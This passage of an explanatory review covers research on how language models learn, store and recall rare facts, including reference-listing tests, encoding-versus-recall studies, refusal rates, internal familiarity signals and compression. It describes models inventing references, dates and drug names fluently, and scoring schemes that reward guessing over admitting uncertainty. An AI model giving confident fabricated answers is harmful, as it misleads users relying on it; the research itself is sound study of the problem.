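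The estimate of $10^{18}$ parameters is much less reliable. Such a model would be almost six million times larger than the largest BLOOM model, while the models used to fit the line differed in size by a factor of only about 300. The target was also demanding, because the people could read the answer in the text and the models had to recall it. Smith and colleagues later estimated that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score highly on a different task, listing real publications on a topic with only 32 known works. That is about 30 times larger than the largest model of known size they tested, but 20,000 times smaller than the earlier figure. The forecast is best read as a warning that learning rarer and rarer facts takes large increases in model size.

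### References on familiar and unfamiliar topics

Smith and colleagues asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the scholarly catalogue OpenAlex, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service, SourceVerify, checked the 8,913 references the models produced by comparing each one's title, authors, year, publication venue and identifier with existing records. Matching details raised a reference's score, and contradicted details lowered it. The researchers then multiplied this score by a rating of how relevant the reference was to the topic.

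Their main analysis covers 16 models from four families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. All 16 are "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. The fitted formula is

$$\text{score} = \sigma\left(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex. The function $\sigma$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near zero at first, climbs, and levels off near one. The formula gives these scores:

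| Model size | 100 works on the topic | 10,000 works | 1 million works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

According to the formula, making a model ten times larger has the same effect as multiplying the number of works on the topic by about 1,600. The published coefficients give about 33 trillion parameters for the rural dropout topic, less than the 50 trillion that Smith and colleagues state.

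Model size and topic frequency together explain 60% of the variation in scores, while size alone explains 42%. Within single model families the figure rises to between 74% and 94%, but those fits use only three to six models each. Much of the remaining variation comes from differences in training, since scores for models of the same size differed by as much as 0.23.

Smith and colleagues base the formula on their signal-to-noise account of recall. The noise is the typical overlap between two random directions, about $1/\sqrt{N}$ in a space of $N$ dimensions, and it shrinks as the model grows. The signal for a fact grows with the fact's frequency $f$, and the model recalls the fact when

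$$f^{\beta_s} > \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $\beta_s$ sets how quickly the signal grows. The researchers chose the sigmoid as a convenient way to turn this condition into a score between zero and one. They say that their data are consistent with the explanation but don't single it out.

The references got gradually worse as the models got smaller. SourceVerify fully verified 72% of the references from the 405-billion-parameter Llama model and could not verify 13% at all. At 8 billion parameters, the figures were 30% and 42%. Many of the other references were real papers with some details wrong. The smallest models often reused a template. One with a billion parameters gave nine references on political science topics, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different publication years. Another model used the surname Smith in references on all 24 topics.

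The measure of topic frequency is the weakest part of the analysis. Smith and colleagues had no access to the models' training data, so they used the number of works in OpenAlex as a proxy for topic frequency. That number depends on both how often the literature repeats a fact and how many different facts the topic contains. A broad field also has more famous papers, and the models could choose which ten to list. The formula therefore can't show how often a particular fact must appear in training for a model to learn it, and the factor of 1,600 is not comparable with the 14- to 19-fold drop in Gu and colleagues' threshold frequency.

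Another result from the same data supports the idea that frequency matters within topics. The real papers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model listed had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model could recall papers that other texts mention less often.

One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. The other four checked it against human judgements. In that check, it never accepted an invented reference as real, but it failed to recognise some real ones.

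### Facts that models store but do not recall

When a model gives a wrong reference, it may never have stored the paper, or it may have stored it and failed to retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues designed their test to separate these cases. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. Two questions test encoding and include the text leading up to the answer, four test recall without that text, and four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions. They tested 13 models and collected eight answers to every question, both with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

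One fact tested is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. In the encoding test, the model is given the article's opening up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue the text. In the recall test, it has to name the band's bassist without being given the article, and name the band when given the bassist.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but when they answered without thinking first, they failed the recall test on roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts. In the smaller Gemma 3 family, increasing the size from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts that models had not encoded from 85% to 23%, but the larger models failed to recall many of the newly encoded facts.

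Rarity affected recall much more than encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro without thinking:

| | Most-visited pages | Least-visited pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
| Encoded facts recalled | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |

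In leading models, the recall gap reportedly often exceeds 25 points. In small models such as the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the gap in encoding is much larger.

The recall test is stricter than the encoding test, which exaggerates the difference between encoding and recall. A model has to pass only one of the two encoding tasks, but all four recall questions. If it had an independent 93% chance of passing each question, it would pass all four only 75% of the time. But strictness doesn't explain the whole difference. GPT-5 passed both questions in the article's original direction for only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. For the other 17% or so, it could supply the answer after the Wikipedia text but not reliably without it.

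Models had more trouble recalling a fact when the question reversed the order of the source text. For example, if the text says that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the reversed question asks which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 passed both reversed questions for 74% of encoded facts. Researchers call the difficulty with reversed questions the reversal curse, and have often taken it to mean that a model learns the link between two things in only one direction.

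When the models had four options to choose from, however, reversed questions were no harder than the originals for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the link in both directions but struggled to produce the answer in one of them. Some of the wrong options may have been easy to rule out, though. One reversed question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three members of Friends Again, and lists "Friends Again" as an option. The result is good evidence that models can recognise answers they can't produce, but it doesn't measure how much of the link they have stored.

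Wording made no detectable difference, unlike in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, where models that saw each invented person described in a single wording could hardly answer questions about them. Most Wikipedia facts probably appear elsewhere in other words, so models would have seen more than one description of them.

By thinking before they answered, models trained to do so recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts that they had not encoded. Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for facts from the least-visited pages and 11.3 points for facts from the most-visited. Calderon and colleagues believe that thinking mainly helps models retrieve stored facts rather than work out answers from other facts, because the questions needed no chain of reasoning and the gains were much smaller for facts that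 were not encoded. The Gemma 3 models have no special training in thinking before they answer. When asked for intermediate steps, they gave right answers to more questions but were less consistent.

### Why high encoding rates are compatible with a threshold

Even if leading models have encoded almost every fact on little-visited Wikipedia pages, some facts may still be too rare for them to learn. Gu and colleagues' small models learned almost nothing about people whose biographies made up less than a certain share of the training text.

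The difference in size explains much of this. If the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured held for much larger models, the threshold for a model with a trillion parameters would be about 8,000 times lower than for one with 410 million. That extrapolation goes far beyond their data, but the Gemma 3 results show the same tendency. The smallest of those models had failed to encode 85% of the facts, while the leading models had encoded almost all of them.

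The facts are also less rare than the page views suggest. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers probably give it priority in training, and they note that its facts are relatively prominent. Other websites copy and restate its articles, so a fact may appear many times in a model's training data even if few people visit the page. The test includes nothing as rare as a detail that appears only in a single scanned parish newsletter.

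Some of the apparent encoding may be good guessing, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. The text before the answer can't reveal most of the answers, since the smallest Gemma model usually failed to complete the same passages correctly. But a stronger model can use its greater general knowledge to guess, which would raise its encoding rate even if it hadn't stored the particular fact. Passages about events after a model's training ended would provide a control, because the model could only complete them correctly by guessing.

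The results therefore change where the long tail begins for large models, but don't show that it has disappeared. A model that can't answer a question about a little-visited Wikipedia page is now more likely to be failing to recall something it stored, but it may still have stored nothing about a subject that the web hardly covers.

### Wrong answers and refusals

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li, covers rarer subjects. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity and put them to 201 models. Many of the harder questions ask when a little-known institution was founded. Others ask for a given computer scientist's research field and one paper, system, colleague or employer connected with that person. A question's level depends on which of six reference models answered it correctly. For example, a question belongs to the sixth level if Gemini 3.1 Pro answered it but the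 trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 did not.

On the sixth level, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% and GPT-5 scored 43.9%. The open model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 16.5% without thinking and 46.4% with it. On the seventh level, the typical model scored about 8% and the best ones between 22% and 28%. Scores there are low partly because the level consists of questions that the strongest reference model missed. The newest models in the test date from mid-2026, so the scores don't show what later models know.

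Across 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, thinking raised the overall score by only 2.3 points on average and gave no benefit at the seventh level. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that thinking helps little with facts a model has not encoded.

These scores count only right answers, so a model that says "I don't know" gets the same score as one that invents a date. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also reports how models behaved when they failed to give a right answer at the three hardest levels:

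| Model | Share of failures that were wrong answers, not refusals |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 98–99% |
| Smaller Gemma models | 89–97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% |
| Claude models | 11% on average, from 3% to 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini and nano | 3–4% |

The difference affects how far a reader can trust a model's answers. Suppose two models each answer 20 out of 100 obscure questions correctly. If 98% of the first model's failures are wrong answers, it gives about 78 wrong answers, and only about one in five of its answers is right. If the share for the second model is 4%, it gives about three wrong answers, and almost nine in ten of its answers are right.

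Refusals make it harder to measure what a model has stored. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% overall and declined 15% of the questions at the fifth level. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1% overall and declined 85% of those questions. A change in when the model declines to answer is a likelier explanation for most of the drop than a loss of knowledge. A low score from a model that often declines is therefore best treated as a lower limit on what it has stored.

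The rate of wrong answers also depended on the kind of detail. Models gave wrong answers to between 37% and 47% of questions about founding years, but to fewer than 1% of questions about capitals. A plausible year is easy to produce, and many texts mention an institution without giving its founding date. Even for the best-known subjects, models correctly gave the name 73% of the time but the year only 47%. For the most obscure subjects, the figures were 30% and 26%.

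Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) pointed out in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* that the code for an earlier version of the benchmark did not use the scoring method described in the paper. Bojie Li then simplified the scoring and excluded 89 questions, mostly because they contained names that could refer to more than one person or thing. The exclusions changed most individual results only slightly. The main remaining dispute is about using the scores to estimate undisclosed model sizes, and it has little bearing on which questions the models answered.

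### What retrieval changes

A model with a search tool doesn't have to recall a rare fact if it can find a passage that states it. Kandpal and colleagues measured the benefit by giving models with up to 20 billion parameters a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare subjects. The models now did best on questions with few relevant training documents, a reversal of the usual pattern that had also appeared in people.

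Those passages were chosen to contain the answer, whereas a real system has to find them. A more realistic test used BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and gave the model the top three. The models did better with search than without it at every level of rarity, and the largest gains were again on rare subjects. BM25 was slightly less likely to find the answer when the subject was rare. Because the models and the search method are old, the direction of the result is more useful today than its size.

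If a model asked about alkaptonuria retrieves a page that mentions nitisinone, it only has to read the page correctly. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could do this for biology they had never learned. But the search may find nothing, or a page about a related disease, and the model may then answer from what it learned in training. Subjects that few people have written about are hard for search tools for some of the same reasons that they are hard for models.

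The retrieved text also has to contain the connection the model is missing. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which openly available models failed to identify about 60% of patients' rare diseases, even though the prompt described the relevant symptoms and signs. If a model can't connect dark-stained nappies with alkaptonuria, a description of the nappies doesn't help, but a page that lists the disease's symptoms might.

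### Signs that an answer lacks support

Fluent writing is a poor guide to accuracy, since models asked about rare subjects often give fluent but false statements instead of expressing uncertainty, as Badhe and colleagues note. The subject and the kind of detail are better guides. An exact date, number or reference on a subject with little written about it needs checking, even when the model has described the subject well in general terms. Minor details of famous subjects need checking just as much, since thousands of texts can mention a famous bridge without giving the year it opened.

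An answer that would fit many related subjects, such as "a special diet", is another warning sign, as is repetition in lists. The small models that Smith and colleagues tested kept repeating the same book or surname when they had little else to draw on. Their larger models made errors that are harder to notice, such as giving a real paper the wrong year or journal. Confirming that a title exists therefore doesn't confirm the rest of the reference, let alone the model's account of the paper's findings.

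Comparing answers from different developers' models can help check whether an answer is right. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, when two such models both answered an obscure question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer only about 2% of the time on average. Versions built on the same underlying model did so 30% to 55% of the time, so their agreement is much weaker evidence. A few pairs from different developers also shared many errors. Agreement is the strongest evidence when the answer is one of many equally plausible possibilities, such as a founding year, whereas two models could easily both guess "a special diet".

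A model can fail a question about a fact it has learned. It may be unable to name the disease when given the drug but able to name the drug when given the disease, or it may decline to answer even though it has stored the fact. Asking it to think first or giving it several answers to choose from may bring out more of what it has learned. If it then picks nitisinone from a list of four, the answer still needs checking against a medical source, because a model that has stored nothing about the treatment would be right one time in four.

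## Evidence from inside models and from compressed models

A model that names the wrong drug for alkaptonuria may have learned the disease's name without learning its treatment. The wrong answer alone doesn't show whether that happened, so researchers have looked inside models for separate signs of familiarity and knowledge, and have compressed models to see which knowledge they lose first.

### A signal for familiar names

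Researchers can look for such signs with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Rathi and Radford used to label medical text. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal state by adding up a few directions from a very large set, each of which is active only on certain text. For an internal state $x$, the result is

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j,$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is a direction and $a_j(x)$ is how active it is, which is zero for most directions at any one time.

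In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this tool to look for directions that separate known names from unknown ones. They mainly studied Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and reproduced the findings in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They asked the models for details of basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two details right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the remaining names.

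They then scored each direction by

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}},$$

where $f_j$ is the share of names on which direction $j$ is active. A direction that is active on every known name and no unknown one scores 1. To find signals that didn't depend on the kind of name, they picked the directions whose lowest score across the four kinds was highest. One direction responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the direction for unknown names was active more often and the one for known names less often.

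To test whether these directions affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues used steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the internal state while the model runs:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d.$$

The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction raised refusals to almost 100% for all four kinds of name, and it could also make the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, without steering, but invented details about him when the "known" direction was added. When the researchers altered the model's parameters so that it could no longer use the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the two larger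 models.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had finished pretraining but had no chat training. The directions still controlled refusals in the chat model, so chat training seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal. The signal also affects recall. Some attention heads move details from the last token of a name to the position where the model writes its answer. These heads attend more to names the model knows, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to those names.

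These experiments can't fully separate familiarity from knowledge, because they defined a "known" name as one whose details the model could give. The discarded names probably included many that were familiar but had few stored details. An "unknown" name may also have facts stored under it that the model can't recall, as Calderon and colleagues often found. The steering added a direction about twice as long as the internal state, so its effects may be larger than those the signal causes at its normal strength.

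The signal is also a poor measure of how much capacity a topic takes up. Whether a name is familiar is at most one bit of information, and one direction can encode that bit for thousands of names. The signal could be the same for "alkaptonuria" in a model that had stored two facts about the disease and in one that had stored a textbook chapter. Even models trained without medical text represented medical text differently from other text.

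### Familiar names and wrong answers

*Contrastive Projection* (2026) examines what a name adds to the internal state of Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft. The method compares the model's internal states when the same sentence contains a real name or an invented one, and translates the difference into words. For Nikola Tesla, the words included "alternating current", while the invented names produced only fragments of names. The model was less certain about its next word after an invented name, but this uncertainty alone was not enough to distinguish confident recall from confident invention. The real names also belonged to very famous people, who are both familiar and well documented.

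Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, also included obscure real names. He tested four Polish models with 1.5 billion to 11 billion parameters on athletes, cities, writers and musicians, using 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category. Before the models wrote the first word of an answer, their internal states carried information about how familiar the name was. Accuracy depended on model size much more than this familiarity signal did. For the well-known athletes, the smallest model gave no fully correct answers and the largest gave 19 out of 42. Under a more lenient standard that checked only key facts, the figures were 6 and 33.

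The information about familiarity had almost no effect on whether the models answered. In 2,520 answers about athletes, including invented ones, they refused twice and hedged once. Telling right answers from wrong ones among well-known names was also harder than detecting familiarity. Brzezinka concludes that familiarity and factual reliability are distinct and change differently with model size.

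Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses familiarity to control when it refuses to answer. Some of its internal features make it more likely to say that it can't answer. These features appear to be active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it can't find a sports figure of that name, but for Michael Jordan it answers "Basketball". Artificially activating the familiar-name features during the question about Batkin makes the model name a sport more or less at random.

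This mechanism can misfire when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Several familiar-name features were active, although more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and strongly suppressing them made the model decline instead. But the features for familiar and unfamiliar names are only part of the explanation, because activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

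Newer and more capable models also sometimes treat unfamiliar names as familiar. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14% to 20% of invented names. The test examined only the models' answers, so it can't show whether the same internal mechanism is responsible.

### How a familiar name could lead to a wrong drug

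The theory of threshold frequencies suggests how a model could learn the name "alkaptonuria" without learning how the disease is treated. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that using 12 bits of capacity for web text reduces the loss by 36 bits per billion tokens. The name appears 40 times per billion tokens, mostly in lists of inherited disorders, and only one of those passages also names the treatment, nitisinone.

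1. The model learns the name. If 12 bits are enough to store its spelling and the fact that it is a metabolic disorder, and they save 12 bits at each appearance, they reduce the loss by 480 bits per billion tokens. That is far more than web text offers.
2. The model doesn't learn the treatment. Storing the drug would also take 12 bits but would save only 12 bits per billion tokens, so web text is the better use.
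3. A user asks which drug slows alkaptonuria. The name activates the signal for familiar names, which suppresses the refusal.
4. The attention heads that fetch details find "inherited metabolic disorder" but no drug.
5. The model still has to assign probabilities to the next word. It gives 30% to sapropterin, a drug for phenylketonuria, which is a better-known disorder of amino acid metabolism. Every other drug gets less, so the model answers "Sapropterin".

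The sentence the user reads does not show the other 70%. This chain combines results from different models, and its numbers are invented. It implies that a model that declines by default should give wrong answers most often for moderately common names. The model would decline if the name were rarer, and it would know the treatment if the treatment were more common. More lists that mention the disease without its treatment would make wrong answers more likely.

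An internal record of how much the model has learned about a name would be more useful here than a signal that the name is familiar. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) found behaviour consistent with such a record in models with up to about 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on diaries of invented people, with one to eight entries per person, and then asked for all of a person's entries. Small models recalled a seemingly random number of entries, while larger ones, given enough training examples, learned to stop at the right number. But the models may have learned the number of entries as just another detail about each person. The result doesn't show that they would detect a missing detail about someone mentioned only in passing in their training data.

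### Facts that appear only once

Such errors can also have causes other than limited capacity. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on a base model's errors that holds for any training algorithm and any model size. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

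Their proof assumes that each question has one right answer, picked at random from the possible ones, so that no other fact helps to predict it. The training data consist of $N$ questions with replies, which are either the right answer or "I don't know". A singleton is a question that appears with its answer exactly once, and the singleton rate, $R$, is the number of singletons divided by $N$. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

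$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; R - \delta - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $W$ is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, explained below. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers. If 20% of 100 million training examples are singletons, the bound is about $0.20 - 0.005 - 0.015 = 0.18$, minus $\delta$. With only 10,000 examples, the 0.015 term grows to about 0.9, which makes the bound negative and therefore useless.

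The theorem uses the singleton rate to estimate how many questions concern facts that never appeared in training. If a fifth of the examples collected so far are one-offs, roughly a fifth of the next ones will probably be new. The proof doesn't require models to get once-seen facts wrong. A model with unlimited capacity could memorise every once-seen birthday and still have this error rate, because it would have to guess the birthdays it had never seen. A model with limited capacity would also miss some of those it had seen, so the threshold frequency adds errors to those in the bound.

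A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because such a model has a large $\delta$. The term $\delta$ covers the answers to which the model gives more than a certain probability. It is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because otherwise scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss. Later training can make it large again, so Kalai and colleagues say that such errors are inevitable only for base models. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already given a similar bound, but for a setting without questions or "I don't know" replies.

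The assumptions fit birthdays much better than medicine, where related knowledge can narrow the possible answers. The proof also assumes that users ask about each subject as often as it comes up in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when this is false, for example if patients with rare diseases ask about them far more often than they appear in the training text.

Kalai and colleagues attribute models' continued guessing after chat training to the way developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, the model that gives sapropterin a probability of 30% would score 0.3 points on average by guessing it and nothing by declining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined scored this way, and the other gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

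They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability $p$, it can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points, which is positive only when $p > t$. With $t = 0.5$, guessing sapropterin would cost 0.4 points on average. The argument shows that ordinary scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of current models' behaviour results from it. Refusal rates on obscure questions already differ enormously between models, so developers can evidently change them.

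### What compression removes first

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which introduces small errors throughout the network. Weakly stored knowledge should degrade first. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) cites an early example from Hooker and colleagues' work on image models in 2019 and 2020. The compressed models were about as accurate overall as the originals, but differed considerably from them on a small, underrepresented set of images.

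Singh and colleagues looked for a similar effect with 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous" and "recondite". They tested 27 language models with 0.35 billion to 14 billion parameters at several levels of compression. The strongest compression reduced each parameter from 16 bits to about 2.6. They asked each model to write three sentences that included a given word and, in a separate test, to define the word in one sentence. A program compared the definitions with a list of acceptable synonyms. Two other language models also graded every definition and largely agreed with the program about how much each model had lost through compression.

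Three models became unusable at the strongest compression. Most of the others with at least 3 billion parameters changed little, but those below 2 billion lost many definitions. The table shows the relative change in score for some models. The 100 common words are a control set.

| Model | Parameters | Sentences that include the rare word | Definitions of rare words | Definitions of common words |
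|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-700M | 0.7 billion | −8.9% | −41.8% | +3.9% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 1.0 billion | −2.1% | −43.6% | −12.0% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 1.2 billion | −4.1% | −49.0% | −7.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | −34.3% | −61.1% | −29.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | −4.5% | −14.1% | +3.7% |

Before compression, the Granite model correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Afterwards, it replied that "dirge" was not a recognised English word, but still used it in sentences, one of which began "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

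Rarity also mattered among the rare words. Of the words that Granite had defined correctly before compression, it lost 57% of the rarest third and 37% of the least rare third. Five other small models showed the same pattern, and one did not. Singh and colleagues measured rarity by how often words appear in general English, not in each model's training data.

### Writing a word without its meaning

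This result reverses a pattern from the masking experiments. The models that read abuse without having to predict it could recognise abuse but rarely wrote it, whereas the compressed Granite model writes "dirge" but can no longer define it. The request supplies the word, so the model can copy it and use it with little information beyond the fact that it is a noun. To define the word, the model has to supply the content itself, so only the definition test measures production.

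Singh and colleagues suggest that the compression format increases the gap. The format keeps more precision in the tables that convert tokens to and from internal states than in most of the network between them. Copying a word depends mainly on those tables and the nearby text, while defining it requires combining several associations from the rest of the network. They did not inspect the parameters to check this. They also consider a simpler explanation, that defining a word involves many close choices, which small errors can easily change, while copying it is a clear-cut choice. But the difficulty of the task alone can't explain the losses, because the models were much better at defining common words.

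It is less clear that compression removes rare facts first. Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 test of three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, in which compression reduced accuracy proportionally more on questions about popular subjects than on questions about rare ones. They see no conflict, because larger models were also robust in their own experiment and because the popularity of a subject differs from the frequency of a word. The 2026 result could also have arisen because some right answers about rare subjects were guesses, which compression might not affect. Singh and colleagues' own pattern was weaker when they included words that the models couldn't define before compression, and it then reached statistical significance in only two of seven small models.

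Average loss is a poor guide to what knowledge a model has lost. Perplexity, a standard measure based on average loss, rose by 47.6% in the Granite model and 44.7% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but Granite lost 43.6% of its definitions and Qwen2.5 lost only 3.6%. Several of the relearning experiments measured only average loss, so they could have missed similar differences.

When a model is compressed, its total size seems to matter more for keeping rare words than how much of the network it uses at once. Two of the tested models have 7 billion and 8.3 billion parameters but use only about 1 billion and 1.5 billion of them for each token. After compression, the larger model lost 9% of its definitions and the smaller lost none, although Singh and colleagues could compare the smaller one only with a version that was already slightly compressed. Models with about 1 billion parameters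 in total lost far more.

A natural explanation is that larger models have more room for redundancy. Suppose one model stores the 12 bits that identify nitisinone in one place, and another stores the same 12 bits in three. Both hold the same amount of information about the treatment, but the second is more likely to name the drug after compression. Survival under compression therefore measures how robustly a model stores a fact, not how much information it holds about the subject. Survival also depends on how the model was compressed. Two versions of Llama-3.2-1B from different providers lost 61.1% and 43.6% of their definitions at the same nominal compression level. Allen-Zhu and Li could count stored bits only because they had invented the biographies and knew exactly how much information the biographies contained, and nobody has such a count for alkaptonuria.
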